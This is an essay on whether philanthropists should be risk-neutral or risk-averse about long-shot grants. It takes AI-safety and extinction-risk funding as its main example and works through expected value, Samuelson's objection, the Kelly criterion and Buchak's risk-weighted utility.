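# Risk neutrality and risk aversion in long-shot philanthropy

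## Long-shot grants and the terms of the debate

A long-shot grant pays for a project that will probably fail, in the hope that success would do enough good to make up for the failures. Foundations and rich individuals made such grants through much of the twentieth century, in fields including crop science, contraception and vaccines. More recently, philosophers and grantmakers have argued about how far this reasoning extends. If a donor should be as willing to take a one-in-ten chance of saving 5,000 lives as a certainty of saving 500, should she also take a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction? Funders concerned with the dangers of advanced AI face a version of this question in practice, because a grant in their field may only slightly lower the probability of an enormous disaster.

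### A policy of funding probable failures

The grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy has set out the case for long shots in unusual detail. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, wrote in 2016 that it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the overall expected value was high enough. Its main donors were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple who plan to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion.

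Karnofsky compared philanthropy with venture capital, a "hits business" in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His examples included Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill and the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which helped set off the Green Revolution. By a common estimate, the Green Revolution saved over a billion people from starvation. A portfolio with one project like these and many failures would still have done very well per dollar. He also thought philanthropists were better placed than most to make such bets, because they do not need to make a profit or justify their spending to a wide public.

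Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that the historical argument has a gap, since people remember the successes and nobody has counted the failed projects behind each one. He replied that he had not picked his examples from a huge space of possibilities, which helps somewhat. But without a count of the failures, the history shows that hits occur and gives little indication of how often, which a funder needs to know to decide whether the hits make up for the misses.

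In practice, the policy meant giving up several rules that sound like common sense. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence before funding something, seek a high probability of success, or defer to expert opinion, though it would try to know what experts thought. Karnofsky accepted that outsiders would often find the organisation overconfident and underinformed, and that they would sometimes be right.

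The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the commitment to expected value and disclaims any inherent preference for high or low risk. It is a little more guarded than the original, since the funder now says it suspects its models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. The funder also looks for grants whose worst plausible case is "acceptable". A strict maximiser of expected value would not need this separate test, because she would already weigh the worst case by its probability. Coefficient Giving describes the test as a rough substitute for assigning probabilities to every outcome, which it cannot do.

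The funder lists both wins and losses. It began making large grants to David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, when Baker was struggling to attract sustained money for machine-learning methods, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also backed campaigns that later secured cage-free commitments from over 2,700 companies. Its grants for gene drives against malaria have advanced the science but not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, most of which failed because the proposed funding was never authorised. The funder chose these examples itself, so they cannot show whether the whole portfolio beat a safer one. In each case, though, an observer could tell within a decade or so roughly how the bet was going, which will matter later.

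Long shots are also only part of what Coefficient Giving funds. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the organisation raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for demanding strong evidence.

### Expected value, variance and risk neutrality

Both versions of the policy explain expected value with the same two imaginary grants of $1 million each. The first would certainly prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The second has a one-in-ten chance of preventing 5,000 such deaths and will otherwise achieve nothing. The funder calls them equally promising.

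The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If value is the number of deaths prevented, the certain grant has an expected value of 1 × 500 = 500, and the gamble has an expected value of (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500. The term "expected value" can mislead, because the gamble will prevent either no deaths or 5,000. The figure of 500 is an average across the possible outcomes, used to rank options rather than to predict what will happen.

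The two grants differ in their spread. One common measure of spread is variance, the probability-weighted average of the squared distance between each outcome and the expected value. The certain grant has a variance of zero. The gamble's variance is 0.9 × (0 − 500)² + 0.1 × (5,000 − 500)² = 2,250,000. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 1,500 deaths prevented, three times the expected value.

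A risk-neutral donor ranks options by expected value alone. She is indifferent between the two grants as described, but would choose the gamble if its payoff rose from 5,000 to 5,001. A risk-averse donor prefers the certain 500. *On the desire to make a difference*, by the philosophers Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), defines someone as averse to risk in a quantity if she prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same expected amount. For example, a person averse to risk in money would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150.

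Risk aversion comes in degrees. A mildly averse donor might take the gamble if it could prevent 6,000 deaths, while a strongly averse one might require 50,000. Decision theorists have built several formal models of how large a potential benefit such a donor should require, which the sections on risk aversion below describe. In all of these models, a risk-averse donor dislikes what Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, describes as a mean-preserving spread. This is a change that moves probability from the middle of a gamble towards both extremes and leaves the average the same. The 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is a mean-preserving spread of the certain 500.

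### The running example

The main example from here on is a more extreme pair of grants. A donor can spend $1 million on a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, or on a health programme that saves 200 lives for certain. These figures are hypothetical, chosen to make the arithmetic easy and not to estimate what any real grant achieves. A later section covers what evidence there is about real grants.

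"One in a million" here means an absolute change in probability. If the chance of extinction were 10%, the grant would lower it to 9.9999%. People who work on these risks usually measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, and the grant would reduce the risk by one hundredth of a basis point. If there were a million equally likely futures, the grant would prevent extinction in one of them and have no effect on whether humanity goes extinct in the rest.

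About 8 billion people are alive. If preventing extinction counts as saving each of their lives and no others, the extinction grant has an expected value of 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives, against 200 for the health programme. A risk-neutral donor therefore values it 40 times as highly, and would still prefer it as long as it reduced the risk by more than one in 40 million. This calculation leaves out the value of future generations, which would make the expected value much higher but which many people find harder to accept.

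The change in scale from Coefficient Giving's pair of grants matters because it increases the risk relative to the expected value. For an all-or-nothing gamble with a probability p of success, the standard deviation divided by the expected value is √((1 − p)/p). This ratio is 3 when the chance of success is one in ten and about 1,000 when it is one in a million.

The comparison with venture capital also fails. A funder who makes ten independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has about a 65% chance of at least one success, and with a hundred such grants at least one success is almost certain. By contrast, $4 billion, roughly what Tuna and Moskovitz had given by late 2025, would fund 4,000 grants like the one in the example. If their effects simply add up, the whole programme would have about a 0.4% chance of preventing extinction, so the funder would almost certainly have no success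 to offset the failures. Anyone who favours the extinction grant therefore has to defend ranking grants by expected value without relying on results to average out over a career of giving.

### What a donor may dislike about a long shot

A donor who turns down the extinction grant will often say that it is too risky, but this objection is incomplete until she says what is at risk. Greaves and colleagues point out that risk aversion is always aversion to risk in some particular quantity. For a philanthropist, that quantity could be how good the world as a whole turns out to be or how much difference she makes to it. The donor may instead be objecting that nobody knows the odds. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* separates the same concerns and illustrates them with small numbers of lives.

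Outcome risk aversion here means aversion to risk in how good the world as a whole turns out. A donor who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes has an added reason to choose the extinction grant over the 200 lives, since extinction is among the worst outcomes. Rethink Priorities gives a milder example, in which someone can take either a 99% chance of saving 10 people or a 1% chance of saving 900. The long shot has the lower expected value, 9 lives against 9.9, but a person who especially dreads 900 deaths might still choose it. Greaves and colleagues caution that outcome risk aversion can strengthen or weaken the case for preventing catastrophes, depending on the details.

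Difference-making risk aversion favors the opposite choice. The difference a donor makes is the value of the world if she acts, minus its value if she does nothing. A donor who badly wants that difference to be above zero will choose the 200 lives, because the extinction grant leaves it at zero in 999,999 cases out of a million. In a variant of the same small example, the long shot is a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people, or 12 lives in expectation, and many people still feel drawn to the 10 they can almost certainly save. Greaves and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a donor called Evie has $1,000 to give and thinks there is perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance that it would decide whether humanity survives. They say that people in roughly Evie's position often prefer to fund global health and often give risk aversion as the reason, which supports their choice only if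 they mean risk in their own impact.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose probabilities are known over options whose probabilities are uncertain. Buchak uses two examples to distinguish it from risk aversion. Buying earthquake kits for a region with a 30% chance of a major earthquake in the next 50 years is risky, but the probability is definite. A gift to a highly experimental start-up that may or may not reduce poverty has no precise probability of succeeding. In the model she uses, maximally ambiguity-averse donors consider every probability they cannot rule out and value each option at its lowest expected value across those probabilities. If such donors think the extinction grant might reduce the risk by anything from zero to two in a million, they value it at zero and save the 200 lives instead.

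So far, the ambiguity-averse donor makes the same choice as the donor who wants to make a difference. But suppose better research narrows the range, so that the reduction in extinction risk is at least one in ten million. The lowest expected value is now 800 lives, and the ambiguity-averse donor switches to the extinction grant. The donor who wants to make a difference has no such reason to switch, since the grant will still almost certainly change nothing. Buchak treats attitudes to risk and ambiguity as conceptually independent, and a person can hold them in any combination.

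Reluctance to act on poor information can do harm. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that her organisation identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 but then moved slowly, partly because it decided to wait for more data. She regrets the delay because lead harms children irreversibly. Waiting for data is not always a sign of ambiguity aversion, because a risk-neutral funder will also wait if the data might change which grant has the highest expected value and the delay would do less harm than the mistake it could prevent.

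### Existential catastrophe and AI safety grants

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse or tyranny. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies a similar idea to AI. It defines an existential risk as one that could cause extinction or "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity", and it gives two ways AI might bring that about: people could lose control of their future to highly intelligent systems, or a small group could use such systems to seize unprecedented power and keep it.

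Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI safety in 2015. Much smaller funders now work alongside its successor, including EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, which typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, mostly to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The fund describes its funding as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". Grants like these fit the long-shot pattern because the payoff would be very large and a single grant is rarely decisive.

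The running example shows why the payoff is large. The small chance of being decisive takes more explaining, because a $100,000 research grant doesn't look like a one-in-a-million gamble. For the grant to prevent a catastrophe, five conditions must all hold: a catastrophe is on its way, the project produces something that would help to stop it, the people building the dangerous system adopt the result, the result makes the decisive difference, and nobody else was about to supply the same thing in time. Suppose, to invent some figures, that each of the first four has a one-in-ten chance of holding if the earlier ones do, and that the last has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that all five hold.

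A grant that is a long shot at preventing a catastrophe can be a safe bet for a nearer goal, such as getting a project started. EA Funds observes that a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project runs at all, so a donor with that goal may feel quite sure she has made a difference. Much of the disagreement about how speculative AI safety funding is comes from people judging it against different goals.

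McCormick could watch the pill reach the market, but if the next century passes without an AI catastrophe, no one will be able to say which grant, if any, was responsible, or whether the danger was ever real. Coefficient Giving says that when the ultimate goal is this hard to measure (its example is a lower probability of a bioterrorism catastrophe), it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants less informative and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. A funder choosing among AI safety grants therefore has a view about which projects look most useful, and a much vaguer sense of how much any of them would change the probability of disaster. She seldom has a figure like one in a million to use in an expected-value calculation.

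## The argument that donors should be risk-neutral

Defenders of risk neutrality think a wide spread of possible outcomes should not count against a grant at all, because the usual reason for caution with money does not apply to lives. Most people would turn down an even chance of winning or losing $50,000, since the loss would hurt them more than the gain would help. Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, thinks donors mistakenly carry this caution over into charity. He argues that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor does not feel ten times as pleased.

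The argument has five steps:

1. People are cautious with their own money because each extra dollar benefits them less than the one before.
2. Lives do not lose value in this way. The thousandth person a donor saves has as much to lose as the first.
3. The value of a donor's giving is therefore proportional to the number of lives it saves.
4. When outcomes are uncertain, a donor should choose the option with the highest expected value.
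5. She should therefore rank grants by the expected number of lives saved and ignore the spread.

80,000 Hours makes the argument more loosely, saying that helping ten people is "roughly" ten times as good as helping one, so high-risk options can make more sense for altruists. Freethought Blogs' *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) quotes this passage to criticise it. *Donating to high risk high reward charities*, a post on an effective altruism forum, applies the argument to AI. It argues against preferring the Against Malaria Foundation, which by the post's figures saves a life fairly reliably for about $3,000, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works to stop human-level AI from causing extinction.

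Tomasik also concludes that altruists can take riskier careers than other people would accept, and that a small donor should give everything to the charity with the highest expected value, because splitting the money lowers the expected total unless two charities tie. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences…*, agrees about one-off gifts and holds that risk aversion is unjustified when a person's preferences are altruistic.

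### What the expected utility axioms leave open

Few people would dispute that the thousandth life matters as much as the first. The claim that a donor should maximise expected value is more open to doubt, although it can look like a theorem. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions will choose as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The conditions are these:

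- She can compare any two gambles.
- Her preferences do not run in circles.
- If she ranks one gamble above a second and the second above a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
- Her preference between two gambles stays the same when she mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.

The theorem doesn't specify the shape of the utility function. Suppose a donor's utility is the square root of the number of lives she saves. She meets all four conditions but prefers the certain grant in Coefficient Giving's pair. Saving 500 people for certain has a utility of √500, or about 22.4, while a 10% chance of saving 5,000 has an expected utility of 0.1 × √5,000, or about 7.1. She would refuse the 10% gamble if success would save fewer than 50,000 people.

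This donor can agree that all lives are equally valuable. Her utility function describes her choices among gambles, so it already includes her attitude to risk, and the axioms don't require it to match her judgement of how good each outcome is. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) finds a similar confusion in discussions of gambling, where people treat a bet's payoff as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The argument for risk neutrality needs the further premise that a donor should maximise the expected value of goodness itself.

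We can support that premise by looking at the gamble from the position of the people it might save. If both grants serve the same 5,000 people, and the certain grant saves 500 of them, picked by lottery, then each person has a one-in-ten chance of being saved under either grant. None of them has a selfish reason to prefer the certain one. A donor who insists on it must care about something besides each person's prospects, such as avoiding the outcome in which all 5,000 die. But this reasoning does not settle the choice between the extinction grant and the health programme, because the 200 people the programme would save have a great deal to lose if the money goes elsewhere, while each of the other 8 billion would gain a one-in-a-million chance of survival.

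A donor can also reject the axioms. Buchak and some other philosophers think a rational person may be averse to risk even in utility, a view discussed in the next section.

### Why small gambles carry a small risk premium

Someone who is risk-averse about the world as a whole may still be almost risk-neutral about ordinary grants, because any one grant is tiny compared with everything else of value. The risk premium measures how far someone is from risk-neutral about a gamble. It is the amount of expected value they would give up to replace the gamble with a certainty.

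Let W be the total value of the world without the grant, and let X be the uncertain value that the grant adds, with mean m and variance σ². The donor's utility function u flattens as value rises. Her risk premium π is the number that makes her indifferent between the gamble and a slightly smaller sure gain:

E[u(W + X)] = u(W + m − π)

If X is small beside W, a short stretch of the curve around W + m gives a good approximation to both sides. On the left, deviations of X from its mean average out to zero and their squares average out to σ², which gives u(W + m) + ½u″σ². The right side is close to u(W + m) − πu′. Setting the two equal gives

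π ≈ ½Aσ², where A = −u″/u′

The coefficient of risk aversion, A, measures how sharply the utility function bends. If W is uncertain but independent of X, the same formula holds with u″ and u′ averaged over the possible values of W.

Variance grows with the square of a gamble's size, and so does the premium. Suppose a person has $100,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so A is one divided by her wealth. By the formula, she would pay $12,500 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $50,000 (the exact figure is about $13,400). If the stake were $5,000, one-tenth the size, she would pay only $125, one-hundredth as much.

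Suppose a donor has the same logarithmic utility over the number of people alive, about 8 billion. The 10% chance of saving 5,000 people has a variance of 2,250,000, so her risk premium is ½ × 2,250,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about 0.00014 of a life, against an expected gain of 500 lives. She is risk-averse in principle, but her aversion makes no practical difference for a grant of this kind. Risk aversion can make a practical difference for a donor who cares about risk in her own impact, because she compares the 5,000 lives with the other lives she has saved rather than with all the lives in the world.

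The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind applied this reasoning to governments in 1970, in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*. If n taxpayers share a risky project equally, each bears a variance of σ²/n² and so a premium of ½Aσ²/n². The n premiums add up to ½Aσ²/n, which approaches zero as the population grows. For example, suppose a project's return has a standard deviation of $100 million, and 10 million people share it, each with $100,000 and logarithmic utility. The total cost of the risk is then about $5,000. Arrow and Lind concluded that governments should ignore uncertainty when they evaluate such investments. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner 1979) quotes a passage in which they stress that this result comes from spreading each project's risk over many people, not from pooling many projects.

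Baumstark and Gollier (2014), in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, state two of the theorem's strong conditions. A project's benefits must be independent of the risks facing the whole economy, and a large population must share them. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, think the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. Returns on infrastructure, for instance, tend to rise and fall with national income, so they are not independent. Even an otherwise independent project can lose its independence when its returns are taxed, because the taxes change what other people pay or receive. Foldes and Rees also exclude public goods, because their benefits are not a fixed amount divided among people, and so each person's share does not shrink as the population grows.

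A grant to prevent extinction meets neither condition. Each person's stake is her own life, however many others are alive, and the grant pays off only in futures where everything else of value would have been lost. The payoff is also as large as W, which is too large for the formula's approximation to hold. With logarithmic utility, the formula would give a premium of about 4,000 lives, half the grant's expected value of 8,000. That figure is unreliable, and even its sign may be wrong, because a gamble that pays off in the worst futures works like insurance. The small-donor argument therefore supports being nearly risk-neutral when funding a vaccine or a cage-free campaign, but not when funding work to prevent extinction.

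### Many bets and Samuelson's objection

Another defence of risk neutrality appeals to the long run. A donor might refuse to give up saving 500 lives for certain in exchange for a 10% chance of saving 6,000. But if she made 100 such swaps and the projects were independent, she would have about a 32% chance of saving fewer people than with the certain grants. With 1,000 swaps, the chance would fall to about 4%. Always choosing the option with the higher expected value therefore looks much safer as a policy than any single one of those choices does.

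Paul Samuelson, another economist, attacked a version of this reasoning in 1963. He had offered his lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. A hundred tosses look attractive because the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing any money is about one in 2,300. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson called the colleague's reasoning a fallacy of large numbers.

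His proof works backwards from the last toss. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss whatever his wealth. After 99 tosses he would want to refuse the hundredth, however the others had gone, so a package of 100 is worse for him than a package of 99. By the same reasoning, 99 is worse than 98, and so on down to none, so he should refuse the package of 100. Ross (1999) explains that the colleague misapplied the law of large numbers, which concerns the average result per bet. A gambler wins or loses the total, and the variance of the total grows with each bet.

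Samuelson's conclusion depends on the person refusing the bet at every level of wealth. Ross and others found examples of people who maximise expected utility and would refuse one bet but accept many. But Whelan shows in *Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers with decreasing absolute risk aversion* that this cannot happen if a person's risk aversion declines as she grows richer. Such a person needs more wealth to accept a larger package of bets, so if she would accept a hundred, she would also accept one.

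Samuelson's colleague could decline his bet and keep what he had, but a donor who declines a long shot funds the certain programme instead, and each certain grant adds 500 lives to her total. The square-root donor would refuse a 10% chance of saving 6,000 lives if she had saved nobody, but would accept it once she had saved about 5,400 people. Faced with 100 such choices at once, she would rather take the long shot every time than the certain grant every time. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) reaches a similar result for a person who repeatedly chooses between a sure reward and a gamble with a higher average. If there are enough choices, that person should take the gamble every time, and adding up the utilities they would assign to each choice in isolation gives the wrong answer.

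Making many grants that each have a one-in-ten chance of success can therefore bring a moderately risk-averse donor close to risk neutrality about them. Repeating the extinction grant has little such effect, because even thousands of these grants would almost certainly all fail.

### Diminishing returns and shared fortunes

The argument so far has counted lives, but donors give dollars, and the good a dollar does depends on how much other money is available for the same work. Tomasik notes that a new charity needs its first gifts far more than later ones, because the first gifts determine whether it gets started at all. An established charity with a budget of around $1 million could use a few hundred thousand dollars more, with each dollar doing nearly as much good as the last. He guesses that $1 billion would do no more than 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, because he could not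 find hundreds of projects as good as the best few.

Small donors often assume they can ignore this because their own gifts are too small to affect the returns. Paul Christiano had the same first reaction, and in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013) he explains why it is wrong. His investments rise and fall with the stock market, as other donors' do, so he tends to have extra money when they also have more to give and charities need it least.

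Tomasik gives an example in which a charity prevents one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar after that. Suppose the charity will have $110 million if markets rise and $90 million if they fall, with equal probability. A small donor can hold $1,000 in cash or in shares that will be worth $1,200 if markets rise and $800 if they fall. The cash will prevent 950 units on average and the shares only 940, although both have the same expected value in dollars. In terms of the earlier derivation, the donor's gamble is small but not independent of W.

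In 2022, several funders of the same movement became poorer at once when cryptocurrency prices crashed and the technology companies Meta and Asana, the main sources of Moskovitz's fortune, lost most of their value.

Writers disagree about how cautious this should make a donor. Christiano still favours risky investments because shares have historically returned more than enough to justify their risk even under logarithmic utility, and he thinks returns to most causes diminish more slowly than logarithmic utility implies. The forum essay *Against much financial risk tolerance* argues that writers in the movement have generally recommended too much risk. A commenter replies that money for poor countries can always go to new recipients, and that those countries' needs follow rich-world stock markets only weakly. The essay concedes that its author knows of no good estimate of how closely the cost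 of saving a life follows the market.

A donor can accept all of this and remain risk-neutral about lives. She is cautious with dollars because she wants to maximise the expected good they do. A large donor may also fund several projects because returns diminish and because she may learn which projects work. Tomasik recommends spreading money among new charities for both reasons.

### Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing game

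The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in January 2022 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

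Bankman-Fried first checked that the two Earths would not interact, because if they did, a second one might not double the value. He also wondered how anyone would know that these were the real odds. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered "not necessarily" and said it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so after ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times the starting value. The chance of winning all ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%, in which case there are 1,024 Earths. Otherwise, nothing is left. A risk-neutral player has the same reason to continue after every win, so she never stops and is certain to lose everything eventually. Any fixed number of rounds has a higher expected value than stopping at once, but the policy of always playing one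 more round has an expected value of zero.

Repetition hurts here because the results multiply. *Sleeping Kelly* discusses a milder case, a coin toss that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Her expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss leave her with 90% of what she had. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 0.5% left. Many separate tosses played at the same time would be a very good investment. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) criticises a decision theory textbook for overlooking this difference when it advises readers to repeat any game with a favourable expected value.

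Gamblers often maximise the average growth rate of their wealth, a policy known as the Kelly criterion, which rules out staking everything on one toss. But Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, showed that a strategy virtually certain to come out ahead in a long sequence of bets need not have the highest expected utility. Someone whose utility is proportional to the number of Earths gives a rare run of wins weight in proportion to its huge payoff. She would have reason to adopt the Kelly criterion only if she valued each extra Earth less than the last.

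Cowen's game is a demanding test of risk neutrality because only the linearity argument supports playing. The small-donor argument does not apply when everything is at stake, and the separate universes rule out diminishing returns. Many people who find the linearity argument persuasive for ordinary grants would still refuse to play.

Refusing Cowen's game is good evidence against exact risk neutrality, but it gives donors little reason to play safe, because even very slight risk aversion is enough to explain it. A person whose utility rises with the 0.97 power of the number of Earths would turn down every round, since 0.51 × 2^0.97 is just under 1. If she applied the same function to the lives her grants save, she would take Coefficient Giving's gamble once its payoff rose from 5,000 lives to about 5,370. She would also value the extinction grant about 24 times as much as the 200 certain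 lives, compared with 40 times for a risk-neutral donor.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Marginal Revolution, a blog that Cowen co-writes, reprinted the exchange in 2024 under the title *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. But the collapse is weak evidence about whether a donor should rank grants by expected value, because a single ruinous outcome can follow a good bet or a bad one. FTX's customers lost access to money they had never agreed to gamble, and nothing in the five steps allows a donor to stake other people's deposits. A full calculation would have included their losses and the harm to charities that were relying on Bankman-Fried's grants.

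The case does show how badly risk neutrality about good can go wrong when someone treats it as risk neutrality about dollars. Bankman-Fried had become the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects, according to 80,000 Hours' interview *Sam Bankman-Fried high risk approach to crypto*. The organisation withdrew the interview's endorsement of him that same November. Diminishing returns matter at that scale. If the good done is proportional to a constant power of the money spent, Tomasik's guess implies that doubling a fortune multiplies the good it does by about 1.77 to 1.87. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling the fortune and a 49% chance of losing it would then cut the expected good by between 5% and 10%. Bankman-Fried would probably have rejected the guess, since he told Cowen he could see billions of dollars a year being spent extremely effectively.

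A risk-neutral bettor is also very vulnerable to mistakes about the odds. If the true chance of winning Cowen's game were 49%, each round would lower the expected value by 2%, but a risk-neutral player who believed the chance was 51% would still stake everything. A slightly risk-averse player would decline the bet at either probability.

### Optimistic estimates

A risk-neutral funder can also favour safer grants. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own estimates tend to be too optimistic, and says that failed bets can do harm, as when a badly run advocacy campaign sets back the policy it was meant to promote. For both reasons, it may choose a safer grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated expected value.

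Suppose long shots that the funder rates at 10% succeed only 7% of the time. The gamble on 5,000 lives then saves 350 lives in expectation, or about 331 if each failure also does harm equivalent to 20 deaths. A risk-neutral funder who knew this would choose the certain 500. Deciding how far to mark down an estimate is a separate problem, and it gets harder as claimed payoffs grow. For the extinction grant, saving 200 lives for certain is the better choice only if the funder has overstated the reduction in risk by more than a factor of 40, and the funder has no record of past successes and failures that could reveal an error that large.

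## Risk aversion about how the world turns out

A donor who is averse to risk in how the world turns out usually has more reason than a risk-neutral donor to choose the grant to reduce extinction risk over saving 200 lives for certain. But she can instead prefer to save the 200 lives if she thinks humanity might survive into a future worse than extinction.

### Two possible outcomes

Suppose that humanity will either survive or go extinct, that survival is better, and that nothing else affects how good the world is. A grant raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.0001%. The world is certain to be at least as good as extinction either way, but the grant makes it slightly more likely to be as good as survival. The grant therefore stochastically dominates doing nothing, which means that for every level of value, it is at least as likely to lead to a world at least that good, and for some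 level it is more likely. Anyone whose preferences respect stochastic dominance will prefer the lower chance of extinction, whatever her attitude to risk.

By making the grant, the donor forgoes the 200 lives that the same $1 million would have saved through the health programme. The health programme could lead to a world that the grant cannot produce, in which humanity survives with 200 more people. Neither option dominates the other, so her attitude to risk now affects how many certain lives she should give up for a slightly better chance of human survival.

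### Buchak's rule

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility gives one way to work out that number. List an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. The option guarantees at least the worst outcome and offers some chance of each improvement on it. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting at least that far. Buchak first passes this probability through a weighting function r:

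REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ the utility of the next worst, and P₂ the probability of getting at least u₂. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.64 and a probability of 0.4 gets 0.16, so improvements count for proportionally less as they become less likely. Buchak describes a trip to the beach with a 20% chance of a utility of 2, a 40% chance of 3 and a 40% chance of 6. Its expected utility is 4, but with r(q) = q² its value is only 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

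Buchak thinks a rational person may give more weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Her rule allows a common pattern of choices, first described by the economist Maurice Allais, that ordinary expected utility forbids. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give a version of it in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. A person prefers a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 1% chance of a large benefit, a 1% chance of nothing and a 98% chance of the small benefit. She also prefers a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. She cannot be maximising expected utility, because her first choice would then imply that the large benefit is worth less than twice the small one, and her second that it is worth more than twice. Under Buchak's rule with r(q) = q², she can consistently make both choices if, for example, the large benefit is worth ten times the small one.

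We can apply the rule to the running example by counting extinction as zero and survival as 8 billion lives. If the chance of survival is 90%, the world has a risk-weighted value of 0.9² × 8 billion, or 6.48 billion lives. The extinction grant adds (0.900001² − 0.9²) × 8 billion, or about 14,400 weighted lives, 1.8 times the 8,000 a risk-neutral donor would count. The health programme's 200 lives still count as 200, because they are certain. The grant is therefore worth 72 times as much as the programme, compared with 40 times under risk neutrality.

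This multiplier of 1.8 depends on how likely extinction already is. With r(q) = q², it is twice the chance of survival, so it falls below 1 when extinction is more likely than not. A donor who puts the chance of extinction at 90% would value the grant at only 1,600 lives, because she considers survival unlikely and her weighting function gives less weight to unlikely good outcomes. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for AI safety grants only if the donor thinks survival is more likely than extinction.

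A utility function that flattens, like those in the last section, also favours the grant. If the utility of the world is the square root of the number of people alive, the grant adds as much expected utility as saving about 16,000 people in a world that survives. This is because extinction would take away every life, including the first ones, which add the most utility. The slightly risk-averse donor in the last section valued the grant at less than 8,000 lives because she applied her utility function to the lives her own grants save.

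### Small grants and split gifts

The two kinds of risk aversion can lead donors to value small grants differently. A donor with a flattening utility function is almost risk-neutral about a 10% chance of saving 5,000 people. But if everything else about the world is certain, a donor who uses r(q) = q² values that chance at 0.1² × 5,000, or 50 lives.

Uncertainty about the rest of the world closes most of this gap. Suppose the world's total value could vary by millions of lives for reasons unrelated to the grant. The grant is then as likely to succeed when other things go well as when they go badly. The extra weight on bad cases and the reduced weight on good ones roughly cancel, so the donor values the grant at close to 500 lives. Buchak cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's stronger result that, if the background uncertainty is large enough and has the right shape, the option with the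 higher expected value stochastically dominates the other.

The same background affects whether a donor should split her money. Tomasik advised small donors to give everything to the best charity. Buchak imagines someone with $200 and two charities, each of which will add either one or two units of good per $100. Suppose that exactly one of them will add two units, and that each is equally likely to be that one. Giving $200 to one charity adds either two units or four, while splitting the money adds three for certain. A risk-neutral donor is indifferent, but a risk-averse donor should split if there is no uncertainty about the rest of the world. If other people have already given heavily to one charity, she should give the whole $200 to the other, because that balances everyone's combined giving.

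### Insurance, lotteries and steady gains

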